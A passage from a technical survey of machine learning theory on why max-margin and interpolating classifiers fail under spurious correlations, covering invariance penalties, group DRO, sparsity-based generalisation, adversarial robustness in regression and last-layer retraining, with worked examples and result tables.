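This is also why the theorem does not cover a margin of zero. Once a classifier's error on new examples is far below 1/N, it will usually label all N training examples correctly too, even if it was not designed to fit them. If that counted as separation, the second-environment rule would contradict the third claim. The theorem rules out only a margin that stays above some fixed fraction of the noise length.

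Wald and colleagues published the paper at the ICLR 2023 conference as *Malign Overfitting: Interpolation and Invariance Are Fundamentally at Odds*. The preprint's subtitle, *Interpolation Can Provably Preclude Invariance*, fits the theorem better, because the conflict arises for particular distributions and margins.

### A reliable separator that no rule can find

The third claim concerns only learned classifiers. A reliable separating classifier does exist, with a much wider margin than the theorem excludes.

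If we know μ_s in the example above, we can average all 900 labelled inputs and remove the average's component along μ_s. The removal barely changes the average's length or the scores that the examples get from their own noise, so the normalised margin is still about 1/30, four times the theorem's 1/120. The spurious weight is now zero, and the average score of a new example is about 19 standard deviations above zero. The direction μ_c alone would also separate the data, with a margin of about 0.0012.

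If μ_s is not given, a learner has to estimate it. The obvious estimate is the difference between the two environments' averages. The invariant feature cancels, leaving μ_s plus the noise of both averages. That noise has a squared length of 1/800 + 1/100, or about 0.011, compared with 0.00011 for μ_s, so μ_s accounts for only about 1% of the estimate's squared length.

If we remove the average's component along this estimated direction, nearly all of the spurious weight remains. To cancel μ_s completely, we could instead subtract a larger multiple of the estimate. That multiple is 8/9, because 800 of the 900 examples contain μ_s and the overall average therefore contains (8/9)μ_s. But subtracting this much also removes every example of the first environment from the average, leaving exactly the second environment's average, with its margin of 0.000007.

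More data of the same kind would eventually help, since the noise in each average shrinks as the samples grow. But in the theorem, the sample sizes are fixed first, and the features are then made too weak for samples of that size. A learner can estimate μ_c well enough to predict new examples almost perfectly, but still estimate μ_s too poorly to separate the training data by a wide margin without using μ_s.

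Noise affects the two tasks differently, even though both use the same data. On a new example, the noise in w is nearly perpendicular to the noise in the input, so the sign of w's output can be reliable even when w is almost all noise. A training example must lie at least γ from the decision boundary. The invariant feature provides far less than that, so the rest has to come from the example's own noise.

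### Separating rules that succeed

Several separating rules in earlier sections classify minority examples well, some of them provably. None contradicts the theorem, because each works in a setting that violates at least one of the theorem's conditions.

| Separating rule that works | Main differences from the theorem's setting |
|---|---|
| Unequal margins in the 1,000-point example | The minority has θ = −1, and the features are strong |
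| Vector-scaling loss, in the analysis by Behnia and colleagues | The minority has θ = −1, and the spurious mean is no longer than the invariant one |
| Polynomial loss, in the theorem of Wang and colleagues | The classes are unbalanced, but there is no spurious feature |
| Equal scores in the linear task of Puli and colleagues | There are fewer dimensions than examples, and the minority is reversed |
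| Whitened max-margin training, in the limit theorem of Holstege and colleagues | The sample grows without limit while the noise length stays fixed |

The reversed minority is the most important difference for datasets such as Waterbirds, where the smaller environment has θ₂ close to −1, far below the limit of −0.039 calculated above.

With 800 examples at θ = 1 and 100 at θ = −1, a learner can cancel the spurious feature exactly by making T₁ = T₂, which gives each minority example a coefficient eight times as large as each majority example. The two environments' copies of μ_s then cancel, while their copies of μ_c add up. For a w of length 1, the coefficients are 0.0118 in the majority and 0.094 in the minority, and the normalised margin is about 0.0118, which is wider than 1/120. When the features are weak, requiring a score eight times as high on the minority produces this classifier.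 The theorem's third claim would therefore be false without its limit on θ₂.

The theorem also covers reversed minorities when the imbalance is more extreme. At the largest allowed γ, the limit on θ₂ falls below −1 once the first environment has about 4,600 times as many examples as the second. Cancelling the spurious feature is still possible, but the minority examples then take up so much of the length of w that the majority's margin falls below γ.

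A strong invariant feature can prevent the failure even when the second environment isn't reversed. In the example with θ₂ = 0, set r_c² = 1, so that μ_c is as long as a typical noise vector, and increase r_s to keep the same ratio. The average of the 100 second-environment examples is then almost entirely μ_c, because its noise has a length of only 0.1. Used as a classifier, this average separates both environments with a normalised margin of nearly 1 and hardly uses the spurious feature. A strong spurious feature therefore causes the failure only when the invariant feature is too weak to provide the margin.

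This comparison multiplies a feature's squared length by the number of examples, then divides by the squared length of the noise. In the 1,000-point example, the ratio is 1,000/1,800, or 0.56, for the invariant feature and 25 times as much, or 13.9, for the spurious one. The theorem's proof needs both ratios to be below a small constant. Neither is, so the theorem doesn't cover this example, even though ordinary max-margin training fails badly on it.

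With many learning rules, rotating every training input simply rotates the resulting w. These rules include max-margin training, gradient descent from zero weights, L2-penalised logistic regression, and the versions with unequal margins or polynomial losses. Such a rule has the same chance of failing for every perpendicular pair μ_c and μ_s, so the theorem applies to every fixed pair, not just to most of them.

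The assumption restricts rules that treat some directions as more plausible than others. A rule built on a guess about where the features lie can succeed on the problem for which that guess is right, but it must then do badly on most other choices of μ_c and μ_s. Pre-training on other photographs also gives an image network information about where the features lie, and the theorem doesn't limit how much that can help.

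### Sparsity as prior knowledge

One general assumption of this kind is sparsity, meaning that the correct rule depends on only a few input coordinates. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) uses it to explain why learned rules ever work on data that differ from the training data. The paper doesn't discuss the theorem of Wald and colleagues, but its results are directly relevant to the theorem's assumption of random directions.

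Aaronson and colleagues start from a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. An object is "grue" if it is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far is grue as well as green, so the evidence alone doesn't favour green. Appealing to simplicity doesn't settle the matter, because "green" would be the complicated word in a language that had "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words. They answer that the world comes to us already divided into features. A rule for "green" depends only on whether the object is an emerald, while a rule for "grue" also depends on the time.

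Their main theorem makes this precise. Suppose the correct rule uses at most k of n features, and the learner considers only rules with the same limit. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of training examples needed for an error of at most ε is proportional to

(D + k log n)/ε.

D is the VC dimension of the rules available on k features, which is the largest number of points that these rules can label in every possible way. Given that many examples, with high probability every such rule that fits the training data also has low error on new distributions that agree with the training distribution on the features that the learned rule and the correct rule use. The distributions may differ in any way on the other features.

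The dependence on n is mild, since log n is only 26 in the example with 200 billion dimensions. So if we know that the features lie along individual coordinates, we can find them among 200 billion candidates from few examples.

The third claim of Wald and colleagues fails given the same knowledge. Suppose μ_c and μ_s each lie along one coordinate, though we don't know which. For each coordinate, we average yx separately in the two environments. The invariant coordinate averages 0.0012 in both, while the spurious one averages 0.0105 in the first and almost zero in the second. All the other averages are below about 0.000002 in size, so these two coordinates are unmistakable. We can then delete the spurious coordinate and average all 900 labelled inputs as before, which gives a robust classifier with a normalised margin of 1/30. No rule could find such a reliable separator when the directions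 were random.

### Which kind of margin to maximise

A learner doesn't have to search for the coordinates explicitly. It can use a different kind of max-margin classifier, which minimises the sum of the absolute weights (the L1 norm) instead of the sum of their squares:

minimise Σ|w_j| subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

This criterion favours a few large weights over many small ones, so it isn't indifferent to rotation.

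In the ordinary max-margin problem, using only the invariant coordinate takes a weight of about 849, and so a squared norm of 720,000. Memorising all 900 examples takes a squared norm of only about 900, because each noise vector has length 1. With the L1 norm, using the invariant coordinate takes a norm of 849, but memorising even one example takes about 60,000, because its noise is spread so thinly that no single coordinate contributes more than about 0.000016. The L1 version therefore uses the invariant coordinate and hardly anything else.

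It succeeds here partly because θ₂ = 0. The spurious coordinate is useless in the second environment, so the learner needs the invariant coordinate to classify those examples correctly. If θ₂ were 0.5, the spurious coordinate would separate both environments with a weight of only 190. The L1 max-margin classifier would then use the spurious coordinate alone, and its robust error would be close to 100%.

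A spurious rule can be just as sparse as an invariant one. In an example from Aaronson and colleagues, the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of cats and dogs. Sparsity then favours a rule that depends only on the animal over one that reverses its answer when the pixel is another colour. But if the pixel were red for cats and yellow for dogs, the rule "red means cat" would depend on a single feature and fit the training data as well as any rule about the animal. Their theorem covers both rules, but its guarantee for the pixel rule applies only to test distributions where the pixel keeps its relation to the animal.

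A learner that relies on sparsity therefore still needs to compare environments. At θ₂ = 0.5, a learner that uses both the coordinates and the environment labels can identify the spurious feature, because that feature's average halves between the environments while the invariant feature's average stays the same. It can then delete the spurious feature and separate the data safely.

### Sparse models on income data

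Aaronson and colleagues also tested the link between sparsity and distribution shift on US Census Bureau data. They trained logistic regression with an L1 penalty on 81,451 people in California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on 58,797 people in Texas. Only 287 of the 711 columns in the data came from the features usually used for this task. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, in per cent.

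| Columns with nonzero weight (average) | California, training | California, held out | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.6 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| 42 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| 102 | 87.6 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| 311 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 86.5 |
| 604 | 88.1 | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| 702 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 77.3 |

Accuracy in California hardly changed beyond 102 columns, but accuracy in Texas fell by 9.5 points. Someone testing only on held-out Californians would have had no reason to prefer the sparser model. At around 100 columns, the models also started using columns whose distributions differed more between the two states, as one would expect from the theorem. Aaronson and colleagues present this only as an association. They compared the columns one at a time, while the theorem's condition concerns their joint distribution, and they don't know which columns the correct rule would use.

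None of these models separated its training data, so the experiment doesn't test whether a sparse rule can both separate the data and be robust. It does show that a penalty favouring few features can help under a real shift, at least when someone has already chosen meaningful columns such as age, occupation and education.

### When the coordinates are unknown

The coordinates of a neural network's representation may have no such meaning. The relevant features could be combinations of many coordinates, as in the model of Wald and colleagues. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend their theorem to subspace juntas, which are rules that depend on the input only through a few linear combinations of its coordinates. Any linear classifier is a subspace junta because it uses a single combination, w·x.

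The extended theorem doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but it needs far more data. Its sample size is proportional to the VC dimension of the whole class of rules, which for linear classifiers through the origin equals the number of input dimensions, n. The number of examples needed to find one relevant direction therefore grows in proportion to n, while the number needed to find one relevant coordinate grew only with log n. In the example above, the required sample size goes from 26 to 200 billion, and the learner has 900 examples.

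A VC bound has to hold for the worst input distribution, so this doesn't prove that learning must fail. Wald and colleagues show that low robust error is possible in their model with far fewer examples than dimensions. But it isn't guaranteed there for every linear rule that fits the data, and their theorem shows that rules with a fixed margin are among those that fail. Aaronson and colleagues list the role of the maximum margin in generalising to new distributions as an open problem.

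## Learning rules that do not separate the training data

To prove that a robust classifier is learnable, Wald and colleagues fit a separate classifier in each of two environments, then combine the two with a pair of weights. The second stage fits only these weights, which isn't enough to memorise hundreds of examples, so it can't meet an invariance requirement that way.

### The two-stage algorithm

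The algorithm works as follows:

1. Split each environment's examples in half at random. With 800 and 100 examples, 400 and 50 go to the first stage, and the rest are held out for the second.
2. In each environment, average the labelled inputs yx from the first-stage half. This gives two classifiers, w₁ and w₂.
3. Form the mixture w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂, where the larger of |v₁| and |v₂| is 1. Choose the weights so that held-out examples with label +1 have the same average score in both environments.
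4. This requirement is a single linear equation in v₁ and v₂, so it leaves two solutions, each the negative of the other. Keep the one with the higher total of y(w·x) on the held-out examples.

The requirement in step 3 is a version of equal opportunity, a criterion from fairness research. For a lender, it would mean that applicants who can repay get the same average score in every demographic group.

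In the Gaussian model, equal opportunity removes the spurious feature. A new example with label +1 from environment e has an average score of w·μ_c + θ_e(w·μ_s). For the two environments to agree, (θ₁ − θ₂)(w·μ_s) must be zero, and since θ₁ and θ₂ differ, w·μ_s must be zero. Each first-stage average contains one copy of μ_c, θ_e copies of μ_s and some noise. Leaving out the noise, w·μ_s is (v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂)r_s², so the requirement becomes

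v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0.

For (θ₁, θ₂) = (1, 0), this gives v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 1, so the final classifier is the second environment's classifier. The algorithm uses the 800 examples from the first environment only to choose the weights. This is the second-environment rule from the previous section, but here the algorithm finds it from the data, without taking θ₂ = 0 as an input.

For (1, −½), the equation gives v₁ = ½ and v₂ = 1. The ½μ_s from w₁ and the −½μ_s from w₂ cancel, and the μ_c terms add up to 1.5μ_c. The table applies the same equation to other values of θ₂. Its last column uses the feature lengths and 200 billion dimensions from the previous section's example, and leaves out sampling error in the weights.

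| θ₂ (with θ₁ = 1) | v₁ | v₂ | Copies of μ_c in w | Average score of a new example, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.4 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8.3 |

The number of copies of μ_c is 1 − θ₂, so the method gets weaker as the environments become more alike. At θ₂ = 1 they are indistinguishable, and nothing in the data identifies μ_s as spurious.

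Like the second-environment rule in the previous section, the classifier for θ₂ = 0 usually labels all 900 training examples correctly, but its margin is far too small to count as separation in the theorem.

The second stage needs held-out data because a first-stage average inflates the scores of the examples used to compute it. In the same setting, with θ₂ = 0, a training example's own noise raises its score by 1/400 in the first environment and by 1/50 in the second, whereas the spurious feature contributes only 1/9,000. If the second stage reused the first-stage examples, equalising the average scores would mostly equalise the contributions of memorised noise. v₁ would then be about 7.7 times v₂, and the classifier's spurious component would be about 70 times its invariant one.

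### What the guarantee requires

Wald and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's robust error is at most ε. With noise of standard deviation σ = 1/√d in each coordinate, and N_min for the size of the smaller environment, the main conditions are:

- θ₁ and θ₂ differ by more than 0.1;
- N_min is at least a constant times log(4/δ);
- r_s² is at least C/(N_min√d);
- r_c² is at least C times the largest of z/√(N_min d), 1/(N_min√d) and r_s²/(N_min d r_c²).

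Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε, and the factors C depend on δ. The proposition does not give numerical values for its constants. But if the feature lengths are fixed, all these thresholds on r_s² and r_c² shrink as d grows, so even very weak features meet them when d is large enough. The impossibility proof also requires weak features and many dimensions, so both results can hold for the same distribution.

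The spurious feature has to be strong enough because, without it, the held-out comparison in step 3 would consist entirely of noise. The comparison could then happen to select weights close to 1 and −1, which would cancel the invariant feature.

In a more general version in the appendix, the condition that controls the final error requires a larger r_c² when the environments are more similar. The required r_c² is inversely proportional to the difference between θ₁ and θ₂, so halving the difference doubles it. Wald and colleagues don't consider the guarantee very surprising, but most earlier guarantees for invariant learning assume unlimited training data.

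### Invariance penalties stop working

Most methods for learning invariant classifiers have a single stage. They add a penalty to the training loss for behaving differently across environments. Wald and colleagues tested four of these in simulations:

- **IRMv1**, the practical form of the method proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, penalises a classifier if rescaling its scores would lower the loss in any one environment.
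- **VREx** penalises differences between the environments' average losses.
- **MMD** and **CORAL** penalise differences between the distributions of the model's outputs or features in different environments.

The experiments also included group DRO and ordinary training. They used data from the Gaussian model, with 800 examples at θ₁ = 1, 100 at θ₂ = 0, and a spurious feature twice as long as the invariant one. As the dimension d increased, the noise was adjusted so that (r_c/σ)² grew in proportion to √(d/N). Each run was repeated with 15 random seeds. In the two-stage algorithm, the VREx penalty replaced the equal-opportunity constraint.

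In low dimensions, the methods designed for invariance had much better robust accuracy than ordinary training. Beyond about 100 dimensions, they began to fit all the training data, and their advantage shrank as d grew. IRMv1 ended up almost identical to ordinary training. Only the two-stage algorithm did not fit every training example, and it kept learning robust classifiers as d grew.

The squared ratio of the feature lengths is 4 here, far below the 80 that the theorem requires for samples of this size with a margin of 1/120. But the simpler argument behind the theorem predicts failure above 2.5. A classifier that gives all 900 examples equal coefficients contains 900 copies of μ_c and 800 of μ_s, and its spurious component is about 3.6 times its invariant one.

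Wald and colleagues also confirmed that a good separating classifier exists. When they removed μ_s from the inputs before training, the classifier fitted all the training data and had high robust accuracy in high dimensions. A learner that doesn't know μ_s can't remove it from the inputs.

The penalties fail because a classifier can bring them close to zero by fitting the training data. IRMv1 multiplies every score in an environment by a factor v and penalises the derivative of the average loss with respect to v, at v = 1. Under the logistic loss, an example with score s contributes −s/(1 + e^s) to this derivative. This contribution is about −0.27 at a score of 1 and −0.00000004 at a score of 20. Once the scores are large, the penalty is practically zero, whichever features produce those scores. The VREx penalty also vanishes, because the average losses of both environments approach zero.

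This leaves open which of the many separating classifiers IRMv1 selects, and the impossibility theorem wouldn't apply to one with a tiny margin. To prove that IRMv1 favours large margins, Wald and colleagues extend, in an appendix, Rosset and colleagues' argument for an L2 penalty that shrinks to zero. As w grows, both the loss and the IRMv1 penalty come to depend mainly on the lowest scores, so the direction with the widest margin has the lowest sum of the two.

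The four-point dataset of Soudry and colleagues shows the size of the effect. A weight vector of length 10 in the max-margin direction gives every example a score of about 14.1, and each example contributes about −0.00001 to the derivative. A weight vector of the same length that uses only the first coordinate gives two of the four examples a score of 5, and each of those two contributes about −0.03.

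The proof covers separable data and losses with exponential tails. It describes the limit of the minimiser as the L2 penalty goes to zero, not the path of gradient descent, because the IRMv1 objective isn't convex and the proof technique of Soudry and colleagues doesn't apply. In the simulations, IRMv1 without an L2 penalty still came very close to the max-margin classifier, and so did VREx. CORAL and MMD did not maximise the margin, but they separated the data with a margin that didn't vanish, and their robust accuracy also fell as the dimension grew.

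### A fairness penalty on Waterbirds

Wald and colleagues also tried the two-stage approach on Waterbirds. Like Sagawa and colleagues in their 2020 experiments, they trained logistic regression on random features of the pictures, varying the number of features from 50 to 2,500.

They measured the false-negative gap, which is the difference between the two backgrounds in the share of waterbirds that the classifier labels as landbirds. To reduce the gap, they added a fairness penalty called MinDiff to the training loss. They set its strength to 0 or 5 and averaged the results over 25 runs.

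With ordinary logistic regression, the penalty reduced the gap as long as the model couldn't fit all the training data. At about 1,000 features, the model began to fit every example and the penalty no longer helped.

The two-stage version trained one classifier on pictures with water backgrounds and another on pictures with land backgrounds, then learned two mixing weights with the same penalty. Here the penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average, and the reduction did not depend on the number of features.

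The result supports applying the penalty only where the model can't memorise, but the effect is modest. A 20% relative reduction would turn a gap of 10 percentage points into one of 8. A small gap doesn't guarantee a good classifier either, since a model that misses most waterbirds on both backgrounds would also have a small gap. Wald and colleagues say they weren't aiming for state-of-the-art results.

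The test also differed from the algorithm in the proof. The first-stage classifiers came from ordinary training instead of averaging, a penalty replaced the exact constraint, and both stages used the whole training set. Wald and colleagues reused the data because the penalty already depended on few examples (only 56 waterbirds in the training set appear on land). But reusing data can mix memorised noise into the comparison, as in the calculation above, and this may have limited the improvement.

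### Strong penalties and early stopping

A simpler way to avoid separating the training data is to use a large L2 penalty or to stop training before the model separates the data. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) combined both with group DRO, which trains on the loss of the worst group.

Group DRO can improve on ordinary training only if some group's training loss stays well above zero. Without strong regularisation, a network can fit every training example, which leaves almost no loss in any group and so nearly minimises both the worst-group and the average training loss.

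The usual L2 penalty for a ResNet-50 has a coefficient of 0.0001. Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. In separate runs, they kept the usual penalty but trained for only a few passes over the data. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Training | Usual settings | Strong L2 penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 60.0 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
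| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 76.9 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 41.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 41.1 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Ordinary | 65.7 | – | 66.0 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 66.4 | – | 77.7 |

On CelebA, group DRO was no better than ordinary training at the usual settings, but a strong L2 penalty or early stopping more than doubled its worst-group accuracy. These changes reduced group DRO's average accuracy only a little. The largest drop, from 97.4% to 93.2%, came with early stopping on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped, while raising the L2 penalty on the BERT model gave similar or worse results.

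Regularisation by itself made ordinary training worse on the two image datasets. When a network can't fit every training example, minimising the average loss favours errors in small groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training correctly classified only 35.7% of the *training* examples in its worst group, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Avoiding separation is therefore not enough without a training objective that protects minority groups, which here required group labels.

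This fits with two earlier results. Puli and colleagues found that an L2 penalty without group labels didn't fix the failure on their linear task, and Nagarajan and colleagues showed that gradient descent on the average loss relies on the spurious feature most heavily at the start. Stopping ordinary training early therefore leaves a classifier that still relies heavily on that feature. Group DRO shifts weight to the minority from the beginning, so stopping it early gives a better classifier that has had less time to memorise.

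Strong regularisation also narrowed the difference between training and test accuracy, but not equally in every group. In the Waterbirds model trained with group DRO and a strong penalty, the difference was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to each group's loss before choosing the worst group, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant to be tuned. A group with a hundredth as many examples as another gets ten times the addition, so training puts more emphasis on reducing its actual loss.

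### Small perturbations are a different problem

Donhauser and colleagues also show that a penalty can improve robustness, but to small perturbations of the input, not to changes in a spurious correlation. Their model has no spurious feature, and the correct label depends only on the input's component along one direction, u. An adversary who knows the classifier can move each test input by a limited amount perpendicular to u, which leaves the correct label unchanged, and picks the most damaging move for each input.

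When a spurious correlation reverses, by contrast, inputs with the same label all shift together along one direction, μ_s, which does not depend on the classifier's weaknesses. In the models considered here, no reversal, however large, affects a classifier that gives μ_s no weight.

A classifier can therefore be robust to distribution shift but vulnerable to small adversarial changes to its inputs. In the previous section's example with 200 billion dimensions, the classifier formed by averaging the 100 second-environment examples has an error rate below one in a billion for every θ. But it consists almost entirely of noise, so an adversary could reverse nearly all its predictions by moving each input, which has a length of about 1, by 0.00002 along the classifier's noise direction.

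Donhauser and colleagues first consider linear regression with noiseless labels, y = u·x, where u has length 1 and the inputs are Gaussian. Ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus λ‖w‖². As λ shrinks to zero with more features than examples, it approaches the smallest-norm solution that fits every label exactly. Let R be the expected squared error on unperturbed test inputs, and P the squared length of the part of w perpendicular to u. An adversary who can move an input by ε can change the prediction by ε√P, which raises the expected squared error to

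R + ε²P + ε√(8PR/π).

Their theorem gives formulas for R and P as the numbers of features and examples grow in a fixed ratio. The table gives the values of R and P when there are twice as many features as examples and ε = 0.4.

| Penalty λ | Ordinary error R | Perpendicular part P | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.766 |
| 0.2 | 0.517 | 0.188 | 0.746 |
| 1 | 0.604 | 0.104 | 0.780 |

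The ordinary error is lowest with no penalty, as expected when the labels contain no noise. Under attack, a moderate penalty does better, though the gain is small at this setting. To first order, a small penalty leaves R unchanged but reduces P. So with more features than examples, the best penalty against such an attack is positive for any ε above zero. Fitting the labels exactly uses directions unrelated to the labels, and the adversary exploits those directions.

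For classification, they use logistic regression trained on perturbed inputs, where the adversary can change every coordinate by up to ε. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the trained classifier converges to the one with the largest margin on the perturbed data. Their second theorem gives the limiting error only through an optimisation problem that must be solved numerically, so the evidence that a penalty helps comes from numerical solutions and simulations. With 1,000 examples and 8,000 features, a penalty reduced the error both with and without an attack.

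The suggested explanation is sparsity. The correct rule uses one coordinate, and an adversary who can change every coordinate does most damage to a classifier that spreads its weight widely. A strong penalty favours sparse weights and a high *average* score, whereas a vanishing penalty favours a high *minimum* score. To raise the minimum, the classifier must use the noise of every training example, which spreads its weight over many coordinates.

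Wrong labels can have a similar effect. When Donhauser and colleagues flipped a moderate share of the training labels, the data became inseparable and the unpenalised classifier's error under attack fell. They don't recommend flipping labels, because a well-chosen penalty always worked better. Early stopping also helped in their simulations, but they left a proof to future work.

### Every regression method that fits noisy labels

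These results compare particular interpolating solutions with penalised ones. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) instead prove a lower bound for every regression method that interpolates its training data. Their result resembles the theorem of Wald and colleagues in this respect.

The analysis assumes a smooth true function, random noise in the labels, and inputs that cover their whole range fairly evenly, with a density between two positive constants. Without an attack, fitting the data exactly need not slow down learning. An estimator can follow a good smooth curve almost everywhere and jump to the observed labels only in tiny neighbourhoods of the training points, where new inputs rarely fall. But an adversary who can move an input by r can push it onto a nearby training point, where the prediction equals the noisy label.

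The error that interpolation adds depends on how many training points lie within the adversary's reach. With n examples in d dimensions, this number is roughly proportional to n·r^d. While the number is small, the added error is also proportional to n·r^d. If the number stays above a positive constant as n grows, the worst-case error no longer converges to zero. If it grows faster than log n, the error grows like log(n·r^d), because the adversary can choose the point with the largest noise. More training data then makes an interpolating method *less* robust, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size".

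One simulation estimated a cubic curve from 80 noisy examples on the interval from −2 to 2. The table shows the median squared error without an attack and with an attack at r = 0.05, which puts about two training points within reach of a typical input.

| Method | No attack | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial regression | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, moved to within 0.3 of every training label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
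| Local polynomial that fits every label exactly | 0.093 | 0.827 |

The damage depends on how closely a method fits the noise. A method that is allowed to miss each label by a sufficiently large constant times √(log n) can achieve the best possible rate even under attack. The extra error also disappears if the labels contain no noise, so the fragility Peng and Yang identify has a different cause from the fragility Donhauser and colleagues found on noiseless data.

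## Evidence from neural networks

Most of the theorems so far concern linear classifiers, whose features are fixed in advance. A neural network learns its features from the same data as its final classifier. Neural networks also fail on minority groups, as the wide CelebA networks did, but the cause may differ from the one in linear models.

### What is proved about margins in networks

In 2020, Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended the result about gradient descent and margins to homogeneous networks, whose output scales predictably with the size of their weights. If W contains all the weights and f(W; x) is the network's score for input x, the max-margin problem becomes

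minimise ‖W‖² subject to yᵢ f(W; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

Once training makes the loss small enough, the direction of W approaches a KKT point of this problem, a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. Only the max-margin classifier satisfies these conditions in the linear problem, but many solutions can satisfy them in a network, and some have much smaller margins than others.

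A tiny network (not from the paper) illustrates this. Let the score be u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, where x₁ is the background and x₂ the shape, and train on a single cow at (3, 1). To reach a score of 1 using only the background, the network needs u₁ = v₁ ≈ 0.58, which has a squared norm of 2/3. Using only the shape, it needs u₂ = v₂ = 1, which has a squared norm of 2. Both solutions are KKT points. At the second, raising u₁ and v₁ from zero to a small ε adds only 3ε² to the score, so there is no first-order improvement. Gradient descent reaches the first solution from almost any starting point, but proving that takes a separate argument.

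The example also shows that a network can change which margin it maximizes. Setting both factors of coordinate j to √|w_j| in size gives the coordinate an overall weight w_j while adding as little as possible to the squared norm, namely 2|w_j|. The network's best solution is therefore the L1 max-margin classifier.

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a similar ambiguity in a network that learns its features. On one version of their two-dimensional data, a straight boundary and a bent one are both KKT points, so the margin theorem doesn't determine which one training will produce. The theorem also applies only to the late stage of training and only to homogeneous networks, which generally excludes networks with bias terms.

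### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classification network is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network in the ordinary way, froze everything except the last layer, and refitted that layer on data without the spurious correlation. If worst-group accuracy then rises sharply, the features already contained enough information to classify the minority, and the original last layer weighted them poorly.

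Chaudhuri and colleagues' results on Waterbirds and CelebA fit this account. Balancing the groups for the last layer alone raised worst-group accuracy by 25 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA. Vasudeva and colleagues provide a harsher test with the Dominoes dataset, where each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half. The vehicle determines the label, while the digit matches the label in 95% or 99% of training images. They trained ResNets from random starting weights, using either Adam or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random mini-batches. They then refitted the last layer on group-balanced validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

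| Network and correlation | Optimiser | As trained | Digit blacked out | Last layer refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 95% | SGD | 0.8 | 1.7 | 71.0 |
| ResNet-18, 95% | Adam | 14.2 | 20.6 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-18, 99% | SGD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.4 |
| ResNet-18, 99% | Adam | 0.2 | 0.4 | 71.4 |
| ResNet-34, 95% | SGD | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.3 |
| ResNet-34, 95% | Adam | 9.6 | 18.3 | 82.7 |
| ResNet-34, 99% | SGD | 0.2 | 0.0 | 47.6 |
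| ResNet-34, 99% | Adam | 0.1 | 3.3 | 69.1 |

A network that got almost every minority image wrong could reach 71% with a refitted last layer. The last SGD network stayed close to the 50% that guessing would give, so it had learned almost nothing usable about vehicles. The refitting procedure is the same in every row, so the gaps of 11 to 23 points between optimisers come from the features the networks learned. The last layer is therefore only part of the problem, at least in networks without pre-training.

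Results on other benchmarks are mixed too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) reports a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 92.1% for last-layer retraining and 81.2% for ordinary training with balanced classes. On MetaShift, another image benchmark, the figures are 75.2% and 73.2%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

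None of these experiments identifies what went wrong in the original last layer. It might have had a wide margin that depended on memorised noise, or training might have stopped while the spurious feature still dominated. Refitting on balanced data would help in both cases.

### Adam and the largest weight

The optimiser could also change the outcome by maximising a different margin. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its component of the gradient. SignGD, a simplified form of Adam, changes every weight by the same amount η and uses only the sign of each component to set the direction. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so its first step is a signGD step.

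To first order, gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss most among all steps of a given Euclidean length. SignGD does the same among all steps that change no weight by more than η. In the long run, then, one method keeps the Euclidean norm small for the scores it achieves, while the other keeps the largest weight small. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that Adam, on separable data with a linear classifier and the logistic loss, converges to the solution of

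minimise max_j |w_j| subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

For the cow at (3, 1), the ordinary max-margin classifier has weights (0.3, 0.1), so the background contributes 0.9 of the score and the shape 0.1. The new criterion gives weights of (0.25, 0.25), which reduces the background's contribution to 0.75. Adam's limit depends less on a feature's scale in this case.

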